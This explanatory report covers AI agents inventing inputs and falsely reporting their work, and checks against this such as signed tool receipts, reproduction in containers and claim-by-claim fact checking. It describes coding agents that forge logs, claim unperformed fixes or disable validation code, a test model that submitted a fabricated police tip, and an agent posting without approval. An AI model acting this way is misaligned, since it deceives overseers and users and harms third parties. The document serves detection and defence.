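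Taken literally, the definition also covers an order number that the customer typed correctly, so the rates may overstate how often the agents invented something. Larger models may behave differently from the two small ones in the test.

### False reports from coding assistants

Invented inputs are rare among the 547 safety failures that Al Hasan and Biswas collected. One incident involved files or folders that did not exist on the user's machine, and ten involved invented functions or attributes. False reports of work are much more common.

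| Label in the study | Meaning | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | A claim to have done or investigated something, without evidence of it | 86 | An agent said it had reversed a configuration change that was still in place |
| Fabrication | Forged evidence, such as an invented terminal log | 53 | After causing a crash, an agent made up a history of code changes to explain it |
| False assurance | A confident presentation of flawed or unverified work | 50 | An agent called code ready for production when it had 16 serious security flaws |

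The labels describe only what the outputs look like, not a model's intentions. Their counts add up to 189, but one incident can have several labels, so there may be fewer separate incidents. The study also counts agents' behaviour by task, apparently under a different coding scheme. It lists 60 cases of forged evidence in bug fixing alone, more than the 53 in the whole collection, so the two sets of figures can't be combined.

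The incidents come from the public issue trackers of 13 projects, including Claude Code. Votes from three language models narrowed the original reports to 789 candidates, which three people then reviewed by hand. Because the collection contains only failures, it can't show how often agents report their work falsely. The large number of incidents from Claude Code also doesn't show that it is less safe than other tools, since a popular tool with a busy issue tracker will produce more reports.

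False reports are probably undercounted, since a developer who believed that the tests had passed would have had nothing to file.

### A false tip to the police

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic ran a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 made up example tasks and performed them on randomly selected web pages. One page concerned an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a police tip form. The model submitted a tip that included "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026), which quotes the company's account, notes that the page contained no description of a perpetrator.

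The model's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting a sensitive form among four kinds of unintended behaviour and reports that the cases found so far had minimal real-world effects. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police found the tip in their website's records, marked as spam, and it had never reached investigators.

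Anthropic discovered the tip in its own test logs on September 28, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). By then, the logs had contained the evidence for ten weeks. A program could have prevented the submission only by comparing the text with its sources before the form went out.

That comparison would have been simple here. The street name came from the page, but nobody had given the model a witness account, so the claimed sighting had no source. A rule that holds back any form to an outside organisation unless a user supplied its facts would have stopped the tip, whether or not the instructions mentioned forms.

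### Invented software flaws

People also use models to search software for security flaws, which they then report to the project's maintainers. *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) warns that a model can invent the location of a flaw, or a condition an attack would require, and so produce a misleading report about harmless code.

Checking such a report by hand takes time. A maintainer can quickly dismiss a report about a function that doesn't exist, but refuting a plausible, false account of how data moves through real functions takes longer.

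### Tracing inputs to their origin

Sah and colleagues propose "Strict Grounding Gates", which would reject any tool call containing an identifier that had not appeared earlier in the session. They did not test the idea, and a working version would need more detailed rules.

For each input, the check should look for the value in the user's messages, the results of earlier tool calls and the settings chosen by whoever runs the agent. It should not count the model's own messages, because the model could invent a customer number in one message and use it in a tool call in the next. If the value isn't in any of the accepted sources, the check should hold the call and the agent should ask the user for it.

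The check has to cover the first lookup as well as later calls. In the shop episode, an invented name and postcode gave the agent access to an account. A check that examined only account numbers would have allowed the later calls, because the account number would have come from a tool result.

A successful lookup does not show that the input was right. Many customer databases contain a John Doe, and test accounts often have names like this, so a made-up placeholder can match an existing record.

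Tracing needs different rules for different kinds of input:

- **Identifiers**, such as order numbers, should match exactly and belong to the customer whose identity the system has verified.
- **Short values**, such as a quantity of 2, can match unrelated text by accident, so the check should compare them with a field of the same meaning.
- **Calculated values**, such as a refund total or the date of "next Friday", may not appear anywhere earlier. The check can recalculate them from inputs that do have an origin.
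- **Values from emails and web pages** have an origin, but an attacker may have written it. A bank account number in an incoming email should not be enough to authorise a payment.

A value can pass all of these tests and still be the wrong choice. If a customer has two open orders and asks to cancel "the order", both order numbers have a valid origin, and only the customer can say which one to cancel.

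### Comparing reports with a log

Al Hasan and Biswas recommend that coding tools accept a report of finished work only with evidence, such as a record of the commands that ran or a comparison of the files before and after. If the evidence is missing, the agent should stop.

| Report | Record to compare it with |
|---|---|
| "All tests passed" | The test program's result, and the version of the code it tested |
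| "I reversed the change" | A fresh comparison of the current file with the original |
| "I sent the message" | The mail server's record of the message and its recipient |
| "I found no matching files" | The search terms, the folders searched and the number of results |

The evidence must come from outside the model's own text. In the incident with the unreversed configuration change, the agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, also reported that a file comparison showed no differences. A check that relied on the model's description of the comparison would have passed the false report, but rerunning the comparison would have exposed it.

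For the same reason, the agent should not be able to write to the log. An agent that can run commands can often edit any file its user account can edit, including a log on the same machine. The software that carries out the tool calls should write the log and store it where the agent has no access.

### How signed receipts work

Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, describes a system called NabaOS that creates a signed record, or receipt, for every tool call. It uses hashes, as version pinning does, and an HMAC, a kind of hash that also depends on a secret key. Without the key, nobody can compute a valid HMAC for a new record. The procedure has six steps:

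1. The user makes a request, such as a search for emails from Alice.
2. The surrounding software runs the tool and creates a receipt. The receipt contains an identification number, the tool's name, hashes of the input and output, the number of results, selected facts such as the sender's name, the time and the signature.
3. The model receives the request, the tool's output and the receipt's number, but not the secret key.
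4. The model writes its answer and labels each claim by its basis, such as a tool result, an inference or an outside source. It also names the receipt that supports the claim.
5. A separate program looks up each receipt, verifies its signature and compares the claim with the recorded count and facts. If the model says that it found nothing, the recorded count has to be zero.
6. The user sees the answer with a label for each claim or paragraph, from "fully verified" to "ungrounded".

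The signature, as printed in the paper, is:

signature = HMAC(receipt number | tool name | input hash | output hash | time, secret key)

This formula leaves out the number of results and the selected facts, although Basu writes that changing the number would invalidate the signature. Someone who could edit a stored receipt could therefore change three results to five without detection. The model can't do this without access to the receipts. A safer design would sign every field that the check uses, or recalculate the count from a stored output that matches the signed hash.

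### How well receipts detect false reports

Basu tested NabaOS on 1,800 simulated answers in English, Hindi, Mandarin and Spanish. Of these, 600 were correct and 1,200 contained planted errors, 200 of each type in the table.

| Planted error | Example | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Invented tool call | The answer cites a call that never ran | 94.2% |
| False absence | The answer says "nothing found" although the tool returned results | 91.3% |
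| Wrong fact | The answer changes the sender's name | 89.1% |
| Wrong count | The answer says five emails instead of three | 87.6% |
| Inference presented as fact | The answer says that Alice is worried, as if an email had said so | 82.3% |
| Invented source | The answer cites a web page that the agent never fetched | 78.4% |

Basu reports a 91% overall detection rate, false alarms on 4% of correct answers, and 12 milliseconds of added delay per answer. A classifier trained on features of the answers detected 68% of the errors, with false alarms on 10%. Asking the model twice and flagging any differences detected 45%, with false alarms on 12%, and took 3 to 5 seconds.

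The overall rate conflicts with the rates in the table. All six types were equally common, so the overall rate should be their average, 87%. The individual rates are also odd, because none corresponds to a whole number of cases out of 200. For example, 188 detections would be 94.0% and 189 would be 94.5%, but the table has 94.2%. Averaging over repeated runs could produce such figures, but the paper describes no repeated runs. The results therefore support the claim that receipts outperform the alternatives more strongly than they support the exact detection rates.

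Planted errors may also be easier to detect than natural ones. Changing "three" to "five" creates a clear conflict with the receipt, while a slightly misleading summary may not conflict with any recorded field. Basu acknowledges both limits.

A lookup should in principle expose every reference to a receipt that doesn't exist, so the invented calls that NabaOS missed suggest a problem in an earlier step, such as recognising that a sentence reports a tool call. Models also don't always label their claims as instructed. About 92% of answers from Claude complied, compared with 88% from GPT-4 and 85% from open-weight models. NabaOS treats an answer without labels as ungrounded.

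Holding back every ungrounded claim would block many correct ones, because 71.2% of the ungrounded claims in the test were correct. Of the fully verified claims, 98.7% were correct, and most of the errors among them came from wrong data in the tool's output.

Receipts are unavailable when another company hosts the agent and controls its tool calls. For these agents, Basu suggests fetching the cited pages again, repeating calculations and consulting independent sources. These checks add 200 to 500 milliseconds.

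### Receipts and zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a computation ran correctly without revealing the private data. Researchers have applied the method to language models so that a user can confirm that a particular model produced an answer.

Basu prefers receipts partly because proofs usually require specialised hardware and can be slow, with one recent system for agents taking minutes per query. Basu's main objection, which faster proofs would not remove, is that a model can run exactly as intended and still produce a false statement. The proof would then be valid, but the user would still have the wrong number of emails. A receipt contains the tool's actual result, so a program can compare it with the answer.

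The two methods also protect against different people. The same secret key creates and verifies an HMAC, so anyone who can check a receipt can also forge one. This is acceptable when a company checks its own agent. A customer who doesn't trust the company running the agent would get little assurance from these receipts, and might need a proof that the company used the promised model. Basu notes that a system could use both methods.

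### Three emails about the deadline

Suppose a user asks whether Alice has written about a deadline, and the agent replies, "You have three emails from Alice about the deadline." The log shows that the agent searched for all emails from Alice and found three, with the subjects "Deadline update", "Lunch on Thursday" and "New phone number".

| Claim | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent searched the mailbox | A valid receipt for an email search | Supported |
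| The search found three emails | A recorded count of three | Supported |
| The emails are from Alice | The sender of each email | Supported |
| All three are about the deadline | The search terms and subject lines | Likely for one email, unknown for the other two |

The agent has misread an accurate log. Three is correct, but it is the number of all emails from Alice, because the search terms did not include the deadline. A check that compared only the numbers would release the sentence. The check should hold the sentence until the agent has read the other two emails, or replace it with one that the log supports: "You have three emails from Alice, and one has 'deadline' in the subject."

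NabaOS might not catch this error. If the model labels "about the deadline" as an inference, the program checks only that the facts behind the inference exist, and the emails from Alice do exist. Deciding whether an email is about the deadline requires interpreting what it means.

The count can also mislead. If the search tool returns at most three results at a time, Alice may have sent more than three emails. If the agent misspelled her name or searched the wrong folder, a receipt with zero results would still confirm the report "no emails from Alice". The log should therefore store the search terms and any limit on the number of results. A receipt that contains only a hash of the input doesn't show a checker what the agent searched for.

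### When the call is real but the work is wrong

A log proves that a call happened and what it returned, but not that the call did the intended work. An agent could run a command that only prints "all tests passed", and the software would sign a genuine receipt for that output. The check therefore has to confirm that the command was the project's real test command.

Even a real test run can be misleading if the agent has changed the code to avoid the failure. Al Hasan and Biswas found 13 incidents in which agents hid a problem instead of fixing it. In one, an agent disabled the validation code that had produced an error.

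A stronger check is to repeat the work, for example by copying the agent's changes into a clean environment, restoring the original tests and running them there. The check should also compare the number of tests with the previous run, in case the agent has removed or skipped some. This takes longer than reading a log, and it still can't detect faults in behaviour that the tests don't cover.

### Reproducing a reported flaw

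Reproduction also works for checking reports of security flaws. Dong and colleagues built a system called InfraScope that starts from a publicly known flaw in one project and searches for similar flaws in related projects. They studied AI infrastructure, the software for training and running models and coordinating agents.

InfraScope checks each suspected flaw in two stages. It first compares the claim with the project's code, looking for a path from input that an attacker controls to the sensitive operation, and for protections along the way. It then reaches one of four conclusions:

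- **Exploitable:** the code has the weakness and supports a concrete attack.
- **Conditionally exploitable:** an attack would work only under stated conditions.
- **Library risk:** the project uses a risky component but does not expose it to attackers.
- **Not exploitable:** the path does not exist, attackers cannot reach it, or a protection blocks it.

If the flaw appears exploitable and the software can run safely, InfraScope writes a small test and runs it in an isolated container. It retries after ordinary setup problems, such as a missing component, and saves the logs with the report. If it cannot run the test, it lists the unconfirmed conditions in the report.

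Dong and colleagues chose not to rely on another language model to judge the reports, because a report could bias the model, and the model would have difficulty recognising an invented detail without examining the code. A test in a container produces evidence that doesn't depend on how convincing the report is.

In an evaluation with eight known flaws and 20 projects, InfraScope reported 31 suspected flaws, of which 24 were real. Almost a quarter were wrong despite the verification stage, so a person should still review a report before sending it to maintainers. Across this evaluation and a separate study of OpenClaw, InfraScope found more than 20 previously unknown flaws. Maintainers had acknowledged 11 of them by the time of the paper.

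A reproduction is useful only if it tests the real software. The container should hold an unmodified copy of the version named in the report, because a model could write a test that includes its own faulty copy of the code and then find the flaw there. The container should also have no passwords or access to other systems, in case the test does more than its author intended.

If the test fails, the flaw may still be real, because a wrong setting or a missing component could have caused the failure. The check should mark the report as unconfirmed and hold it until someone resolves the failure.

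## Checking statements of fact against retrieved documents

In March 2026 an employee at Meta acted on inaccurate technical advice from an AI agent, which gave Meta employees access for almost two hours to company and user data they were not authorised to see. According to The Verge, an engineer had asked the agent to analyse a colleague's question on an internal forum, and the agent posted its answer there without approval. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating, though a spokesperson told The Information that "no user data was mishandled". The false advice led to this exposure without an attacker having to register a name.

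In security work, the riskiest statements of this kind concern known flaws, patched versions and safe settings. The CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) catalogue numbers publicly known flaws, and a notice called an advisory describes each one. Abdullah, Nugroho and colleagues (2025), in *Using LLMs for Security Advisory Investigations*, gave ChatGPT 100 real CVE numbers and 100 invented ones and asked for an advisory on each. Their evaluator found 96 of the advisories for real numbers plausible, and 97 of those for invented ones. When they asked ChatGPT whether the invented numbers were real, it flagged none of them.

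Looking up the numbers would have exposed all the invented ones, but it would not have caught the errors under real numbers, where 95 of the 100 descriptions had nothing to do with the actual flaw. Only one person rated the advisories, and newer models that can search the web would probably do better. But a valid number is clearly not enough, so a check has to compare the description with the advisory itself.

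Models also recommend patched versions that don't exist. *Making AI Software Development Safe at Machine Scale*, a study by Sonatype, which sells tools for managing software components, examined about 37,000 upgrade recommendations. Older models such as GPT-5 made up the version about a quarter of the time, and the best newer ones about one time in 16. An attacker usually can't register an invented version, because only a package's owner can publish new versions.

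A real dependency version with known flaws is more dangerous than a nonexistent one because it installs without an error. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, gave ten models 1,000 programming tasks. When a model specified versions, 37% to 56% of the tasks included at least one with a known flaw. In most of these cases, the flaw was public before the model's knowledge cutoff. Asking the models to choose safe versions made no meaningful difference, but giving them version constraints from an outside source greatly reduced the number of flaws.

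The usual way to check statements of fact is to split the output into claims, search for passages about each one, judge whether the passages support it, and repair or remove the claims that fail.

### Splitting the output into claims

A sentence is usually too large to check as a unit. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found in *FActScore* that ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and that 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported pieces. A single verdict on a mixed sentence would either reject something true or approve something false.

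Each claim has to make sense by itself. "It affects versions before 2.3" is useless as a search query until the check replaces "it" with the names of the flaw and the product. The claim must also keep its conditions. If the original sentence is "This setting is safe on an isolated network", a check that drops "on an isolated network" will test a different and more dangerous claim.

Some sentences, such as headings and descriptions of the text's own structure, don't need outside evidence. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for research reports written by AI, sorts claims into six types. Type A claims have their own citations. Types B and C have none but depend on a source cited earlier, so a model traces each claim back to the earlier sentence and tests it against that source. In the paper's example, one sentence cites a source for the efficiency of solar cells and the next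 explains the improvement without a citation, so the check tests both against the same source.

Han and colleagues check only these three types. This suits a benchmark that measures how well reports use their sources, but a release check should cover more. The last of the six types covers claims without any recoverable source, such as a statement in the same example that the panels can survive a Category 4 hurricane. Many fabrications are of this type, so a release check should itself search for evidence about such claims. If it can't check everything in time, it should start with claims that could change what someone does, such as a version number or a recommended setting.

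### Searching for evidence

The search query can contain the user's question, the model's answer or both. In *Towards Unification of Hallucination Detection and Fact Verification for Large Language Models*, Su, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared searching with the question alone and with the question plus the answer. Two open models answered questions from six sets. Two kinds of judge, a large language model and a small trained classifier, then looked for errors in the answers using passages from Wikipedia.

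The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a method gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. Adding the answer to the query improved the language model's AUC in nine of 12 comparisons, and the average gain across all 12 was about 0.01. It improved the classifier's AUC in six of 12. These results are weaker than the consistent benefit across most datasets that Su and colleagues describe.

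Including the claimed answer in a search query can help find passages about the specific claim, but if the claim is wrong, it can also favour pages that repeat the mistake. To check the claim that Jenkins 2.2 fixes a flaw, a program could run one search for that statement and another that doesn't assume an answer, such as "Jenkins affected versions" with the flaw's number.

Search engines can match words or meaning. Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar (2026), in *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs*, combined the two, giving meaning 90% of the weight. On 166 scientific claims, the five highest-ranked sentences included a correct piece of evidence for 94.0% of claims. Matching meaning alone reached 93.4%, and matching words alone 92.8%. Each gap is one claim, so the choice of method hardly mattered here. Exact words probably matter more for security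 advisories, because two CVE numbers that differ by one digit refer to different flaws.

The evidence can come from a closed set of documents, such as vendors' advisories and a company's own manuals, or from the open web. A closed set is harder for an outsider to alter but may lack recent information. The web has more information, but anyone can add to it.

Haque, Mehdi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval*, describe a system that first has the model answer from memory and rate its own claims. If the rating is high enough, the system releases the answer without searching. Otherwise it searches trusted sources for the subject, removes irrelevant documents, writes a new answer and checks the claims in it. If the evidence is too weak, it repeats the process with a general web search. If that also fails, it returns an apology instead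 of an answer.

Searching the best sources first is sensible for a release check, but the early exit is not, because it relies on the model's opinion of its own claims. Repeated searches take extra time, and each one gives a false claim another chance to match a page that seems to support it. The check should therefore keep any passages from earlier searches that contradict the claim, instead of looking only at the latest results.

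### Judging a claim

A passage entails a claim if the claim must be true whenever the passage is true. The judge decides whether the passages entail the claim, contradict it, or leave it unsettled. An unsettled claim may still be true, since the search may have missed a document that supports it.

A small entailment model trained specifically to compare statements with documents is fast and cheap. A large language model costs more but can combine evidence from several sentences. With suitable training, a small model can still perform well. Haque and colleagues cite MiniCheck, a small 2024 fact-checking model that matched GPT-4's performance at a four-hundredth of the cost.

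Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues compared one entailment model with three open language models on 2,035 scientific and clinical claims. Each model received the same five sentences for each claim. They also tested a cautious rule that counted a claim as supported or contradicted only if the entailment model and the language model gave the same verdict.

The first column of figures below is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three verdicts. The F1 score for a verdict combines how often the judge is right when it gives that verdict with what share of the claims that deserve the verdict receive it.

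| Judge | Macro-F1 | Approved claims that were supported | Supported claims that the judge approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment model | 0.32 | 56% | 68% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.64 | 75% | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.72 | 87% | 74% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.79 | 94% | 63% |
| Mistral 7B, with agreement | 0.60 | 82% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with agreement | 0.67 | 91% | 58% |
| Qwen3 8B, with agreement | 0.74 | 94% | 49% |

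For a release check, the last two columns matter more than the overall score. A low figure in the second-to-last column means many wrongly approved claims, and a low figure in the last column means many supported claims held back. Qwen3 wrongly approved 37 claims (35 unsettled and two contradicted), while Mistral wrongly approved 236. But Qwen3 also held back more than a third of the claims that the evidence supported.

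Requiring agreement did not make Qwen3's approvals noticeably more reliable. It corrected 11 of Qwen3's wrong verdicts but overturned 133 right ones. With the two weaker language models, it reduced the share of wrong approvals but caused many more false holds.

The entailment model's poor result is probably due more to how the researchers combined its scores than to the model itself. For each sentence, the model gave probabilities for support, contradiction and "neutral". The researchers compared only the first two, so a tiny difference between them could decide the verdict even when the model was almost certain that the sentence was irrelevant. The model got 978 of the 1,025 unsettled claims wrong, and for 61.5% of those, it put more than 90% of the probability on "neutral". On the part of the test without unsettled claims, it was about as accurate as the language models.

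All the contradicted claims came from one dataset and all the unsettled ones from another, so differences in subject or style may have affected the results.

*R2VC* (Dixit and Pandey, 2026) makes better use of an entailment model. A language model writes 16 candidate verdicts on a claim, each from a random selection of the retrieved passages. The entailment model helps score the candidates, and another small program estimates the probability that each verdict is right. The system chooses the candidate with the highest probability, or answers "uncertain" if either its score or its probability is too low.

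On FEVER, a test of claims about Wikipedia articles, the full system was 84.7% accurate, compared with 74.5% for its underlying language model. Accuracy fell to 76.2% when the entailment model wasn't used to help choose a candidate. In this design, a low entailment score doesn't automatically overturn a correct verdict, which may explain why the design worked better than requiring agreement. The system reached 99.8% on a second test, VitaminC, but the researchers had trained it on other examples from the same collection, so FEVER is the better test.

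Two details make the R2VC results harder to interpret. The paper gives identical figures for the language model alone and for a baseline that uses only entailment, so one of them may be a mistake. The printed scoring formula also gives a higher score when passages support the claim, even if the candidate verdict is "false". A clearly refuted claim would therefore score about −0.1 at best, far below the minimum of 0.55, and the system would always label it "uncertain". The actual program probably handles refuted claims differently. A release check would hold the claim whether the verdict was "false" or "uncertain", but it can repair the claim only if the system has identified a source that contradicts it.

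### Repairing or removing claims

If a source contradicts a claim, the check can replace the claim with what the source supports. If no source settles the claim, the check can search a second collection, remove the claim or send it to a person. It should also review any sentences that depend on the failed claim. For example, instructions for installing a patched version make no sense after the check has removed the version number.

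A model that rewrites an answer can introduce new errors, even when it has more evidence, so the check should run again on the rewritten text. In *Beyond the Syntax* (2026), models wrote rules for software that detects network attacks. Adding example exploits to the prompts raised the hallucination rate from 2.8% to 12.9%, possibly because the models copied network addresses from the examples into rules where they didn't belong.

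### Factual precision and completeness

Factual precision is the most common score for a text after this kind of check:

factual precision = supported claims / all claims checked

Min and colleagues introduced FActScore in 2023 to measure the percentage of facts in a text that a source supports. They had models write biographies of 183 people, and human annotators checked each fact against Wikipedia. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. They also built an automated version that estimated the scores with an error of less than 2%.

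*OpenFActScore* (2025) explains that the method assumes that every fact is equally important, that nobody could dispute whether the source supports it, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. The first assumption fits security poorly. Giving the wrong version number for a patch lowers the score as much as giving the wrong publication date, but only the wrong version number is likely to leave a system exposed.

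The score also depends on what the search finds. *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) used the same 183 people and also relied on Wikipedia, but GPT-4o-mini scored only 13.3%. This newer model is unlikely to have been so much less accurate than ChatGPT was in 2023. The retrieved passages contained an average of 11.4 distinct facts per person, while GPT-4o-mini made about 2.5 times as many claims. Many of its claims may have been true but missing from the passages.

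Precision by itself also rewards a model for leaving things out. A summary with one true claim scores 100%, even if it omits the only fact the reader needs. Jafari and colleagues therefore add a measure of completeness:

factual recall = relevant facts covered / all relevant facts

Checks of recall take the relevant facts from the retrieved documents and measure how many of them an answer covers. They can give important facts more weight. On one set of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote the longest answers of six models and had the highest recall, at 44.4%, but the lowest precision, at 28.6%. GPT-4o-mini covered almost as many of the facts (42.6%) with a precision of 38.6%.

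SAFE, an earlier method that Wei and colleagues published in 2024, also uses a language model to judge claims against retrieved evidence. (It is unrelated to the 2026 system of the same name that checks reasoning steps.) According to Jafari and colleagues, the 2024 method estimates recall by dividing the number of supported claims in an answer by the median number of claims that a group of models produced. This penalises very short answers, but an answer could reach the median with trivial facts and still omit the important ones.

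A model can avoid inventing software versions by recommending fewer changes, and a check only for invented versions would approve that advice even when it leaves security flaws unfixed. In Sonatype's study, as newer models invented fewer versions, the share of components for which they recommended no change rose from about 17% to 33%. Most of those components had no known flaws, but the most cautious models still left 800 to 900 critical or high-severity flaws in place by recommending no change.

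Sonatype sells a product that combines a model with current data on versions, known flaws and compatibility. In its test, a small model with this data left 19 fewer critical and 38 fewer high-severity flaws than Claude Opus 4.6 without it. Sonatype has a commercial interest in this result, but the result is consistent with the finding by Wang and colleagues that outside version data helps more than safety instructions.

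### Results for a complete pipeline

Haque and colleagues tested their tiered system on 650 questions from five benchmarks, using Llama 3.1 8B for most steps. A larger model, Gemma 3 27B, compared each answer with the one Llama gave without retrieval. Gemma rated the tiered system's answer better for 83.7% of questions about who held a position at a particular time, but for only 50% of general knowledge questions. Retrieval helped most with narrow facts that a small model was unlikely to have memorized.

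These percentages measure which answer the judge preferred, not how accurate the answers were. The share of claims that the retrieved documents supported is more relevant to a release check. On questions with a factual answer, this share ranged from 66.9% to 86.4% across the five benchmarks, so at least one claim in eight was unsupported on each benchmark, even after the system's own verification.

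One likely reason is that the system scores the whole answer, so if the threshold is 70, an answer with enough supported claims can pass even if it contains a false one. A release check should judge each important claim separately, because giving the wrong version number for a patch is unsafe even if nine other statements about the flaw are correct.

The researchers ran out of search requests during one of the test's benchmarks and lost 64 of its 150 questions, which they excluded from the 83.7%. When an evidence source is unavailable, a release check should hold the affected claims, as it should after a failed registry lookup.

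### Retrieved evidence and the model's uncertainty

Hallucination detection methods often work without documents. They look for signs that the model is uncertain, such as low probabilities for the words it generated or different answers to the same question. Su and colleagues compared 13 such methods with the four combinations of judge and query described above.

The best detection method beat the best retrieval method on four of six question sets for Llama 3.1 8B, and on three of six for Qwen2.5 14B. This comparison favours detection because there were 13 detection methods and only four retrieval methods, so detection had more chances to get a high score.

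Retrieval and uncertainty made different mistakes, so the researchers also combined them. A language model first judged the answer against retrieved passages. If the passages were inconclusive, the system used the uncertainty in the original model's word probabilities. The combined method's average AUC over the 12 tests was 0.76, compared with 0.65 for the same retrieval method alone and 0.69 for uncertainty alone.

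The combination is better at estimating which answers are wrong, but releasing a claim because the model seemed certain would be risky. Su and colleagues note that a model can be confidently wrong. A method that looks for inconsistent answers would miss the invented names that models repeat reliably. Uncertainty is more useful for deciding which claims to check first.

### A security advisory with four claims

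Suppose an operator asks an agent about CVE-2016-3722, a flaw in Jenkins, a program that automates building and testing software. The agent writes: "The flaw can stop people from logging in. The attacker must already be an authenticated user. Jenkins 2.2 contains the fix. Turning off public sign-up prevents the attack."

Abdullah and colleagues reproduce the advisory in their paper, and the check retrieves it from GitHub's database. The advisory covers Jenkins versions before 2.3 and long-term support versions before 1.651.2. In those versions, an authenticated user with multiple accounts can prevent other people from logging in by editing the "full name" field.

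| Claim | Evidence in the advisory | Verdict | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The flaw can stop people from logging in | The described effect is that users are unable to log in | Supported | Keep |
| The attacker must be an authenticated user | The attack requires an authenticated user with multiple accounts | Supported | Keep |
| Jenkins 2.2 contains the fix | All versions before 2.3 are vulnerable | Contradicted | Replace with the affected versions |
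| Turning off public sign-up prevents the attack | No information about this setting | Not settled | Search the Jenkins project's own advisory, and remove the claim if nothing supports it |

The factual precision of this summary is 2/4, or 50%. Deleting the last two claims would raise it to 100%, but the operator would no longer learn which versions are vulnerable. If a useful summary needs the effect, the required access and the affected versions in both release lines, the shortened summary covers only two of four facts, a recall of 50%. Adding both correct version limits to the shortened summary would bring precision and recall to 100%.

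The judge also has to compare versions within the right release line. A simple numerical comparison would classify the fixed long-term support version, 1.651.2, as vulnerable because it is lower than 2.3.

The fourth claim is the hardest to judge because it is plausible. The attack requires multiple accounts, and turning off sign-up might make those harder to get. But an attacker might already have them, or an administrator might have created them. The advisory doesn't mention sign-up settings, so a language model acting as judge could approve the claim based on its own reasoning. Requiring the model to quote the sentence that supports its verdict would make this error easier to catch.

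## Where checking against retrieved sources fails

Searching for more evidence helps correct a wrong verdict only if the search was at fault. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) traced the evidence for 293 claims from the search to the final verdict to find where the errors came from.

A language model with 9 billion parameters judged claims from three datasets: FEVER, a harder version of it called FEVER 2.0, and AVeriTeC, which contains real-world claims. The model saw at most eight passages per claim. In the first test, the collections held only evidence that human annotators had selected, so the search could hardly miss it. The second test used the full collections of 5.4 million Wikipedia pages and 72,768 archived web documents. Accuracy fell from 81% in the first test to 62% in the second on FEVER, from 74% to 57% on FEVER 2.0, and from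 65% to 36% on AVeriTeC.

The table covers the errors on the 228 claims for which the annotators had recorded evidence.

| What happened to the annotators' evidence | Errors, selected evidence | Errors, full collections |
|---|---|---|
| The collection did not contain all of it | 0 | 37 |
| The search did not find all of it | 0 | 28 |
| The search found it, but the judge did not receive all of it | 2 | 3 |
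| The software failed | 4 | 2 |
| The judge received it, but the final verdict was wrong | 56 | 20 |

With selected evidence, the judge had everything it needed in 56 of the 62 errors. With the full collections, some evidence was missing in most errors, but this did not necessarily cause them, since other pages may contain the same information. The two columns also measure slightly different things. For AVeriTeC, the second column counts whether the judge received anything from each cited page, even if it was not the relevant passage.

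Extra searching recovered little of the lost accuracy. An agent that chose its own searches made eight to eleven model calls per claim instead of about one. On another 714 Wikipedia claims, it was right 54.2% of the time, compared with 55.7% for a single search. Anyone running a check should save the passages the judge read and its first verdict, because the final verdict alone doesn't show which step to fix.

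### Splitting: lost context and misleading wholes

Splitting a sentence into separate claims can change its meaning before the search begins. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." An existing method split this into several short statements, one of which gave France's population as 64.5 million without the exclusion. A source that includes the overseas departments would contradict that statement, although the original sentence was correct.

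Their system, TriQua, attaches the date and the exclusion to the main statement as separate qualifiers. On long answers by GPT-4, two judge models classified 7% to 9% of the older method's statements as not following from the original text, compared with about 2% of TriQua's. But when the evidence was already at hand, checking short claims without splitting them worked best, with an F1 score of 86.2, against 85.9 for TriQua and 81.1 for the older method. A release check could use the split claims for searching and still give the judge model the original sentence.

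A model that splits a text into claims for checking can also correct errors in it without flagging the change. Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, changed a year in each of 176 biographies and asked a small model to divide them into claims. When the instructions told the model to correct errors, 170 claims contained either the true or the altered year, and 108 of these contained the true one. The check would then approve the correct year, but the user would receive the text with the wrong one. With neutral instructions, only 2% to 3% of such claims contained the true year. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) avoids the problem by having the model copy claims word for word.

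A text can be misleading even if every claim in it is accurate. Suppose that, according to an incident report, an attacker used a stolen key and the company then revoked it. A summary that presents these events in reverse order implies that the revocation failed, even though each statement is still true.

Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, tested whether checking methods detect true events presented in a misleading order. They had a model rewrite 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes, keeping the events but reordering them to imply different causes. FActScore, which checks each fact separately, had an AUC of 0.50, no better than chance. The best method, which gave the whole text to GPT-4o-mini, reached 0.64. A new claim-by-claim method that also checked the order of events beat the others of its kind, the best of which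 reached 0.57, by more than 8%.

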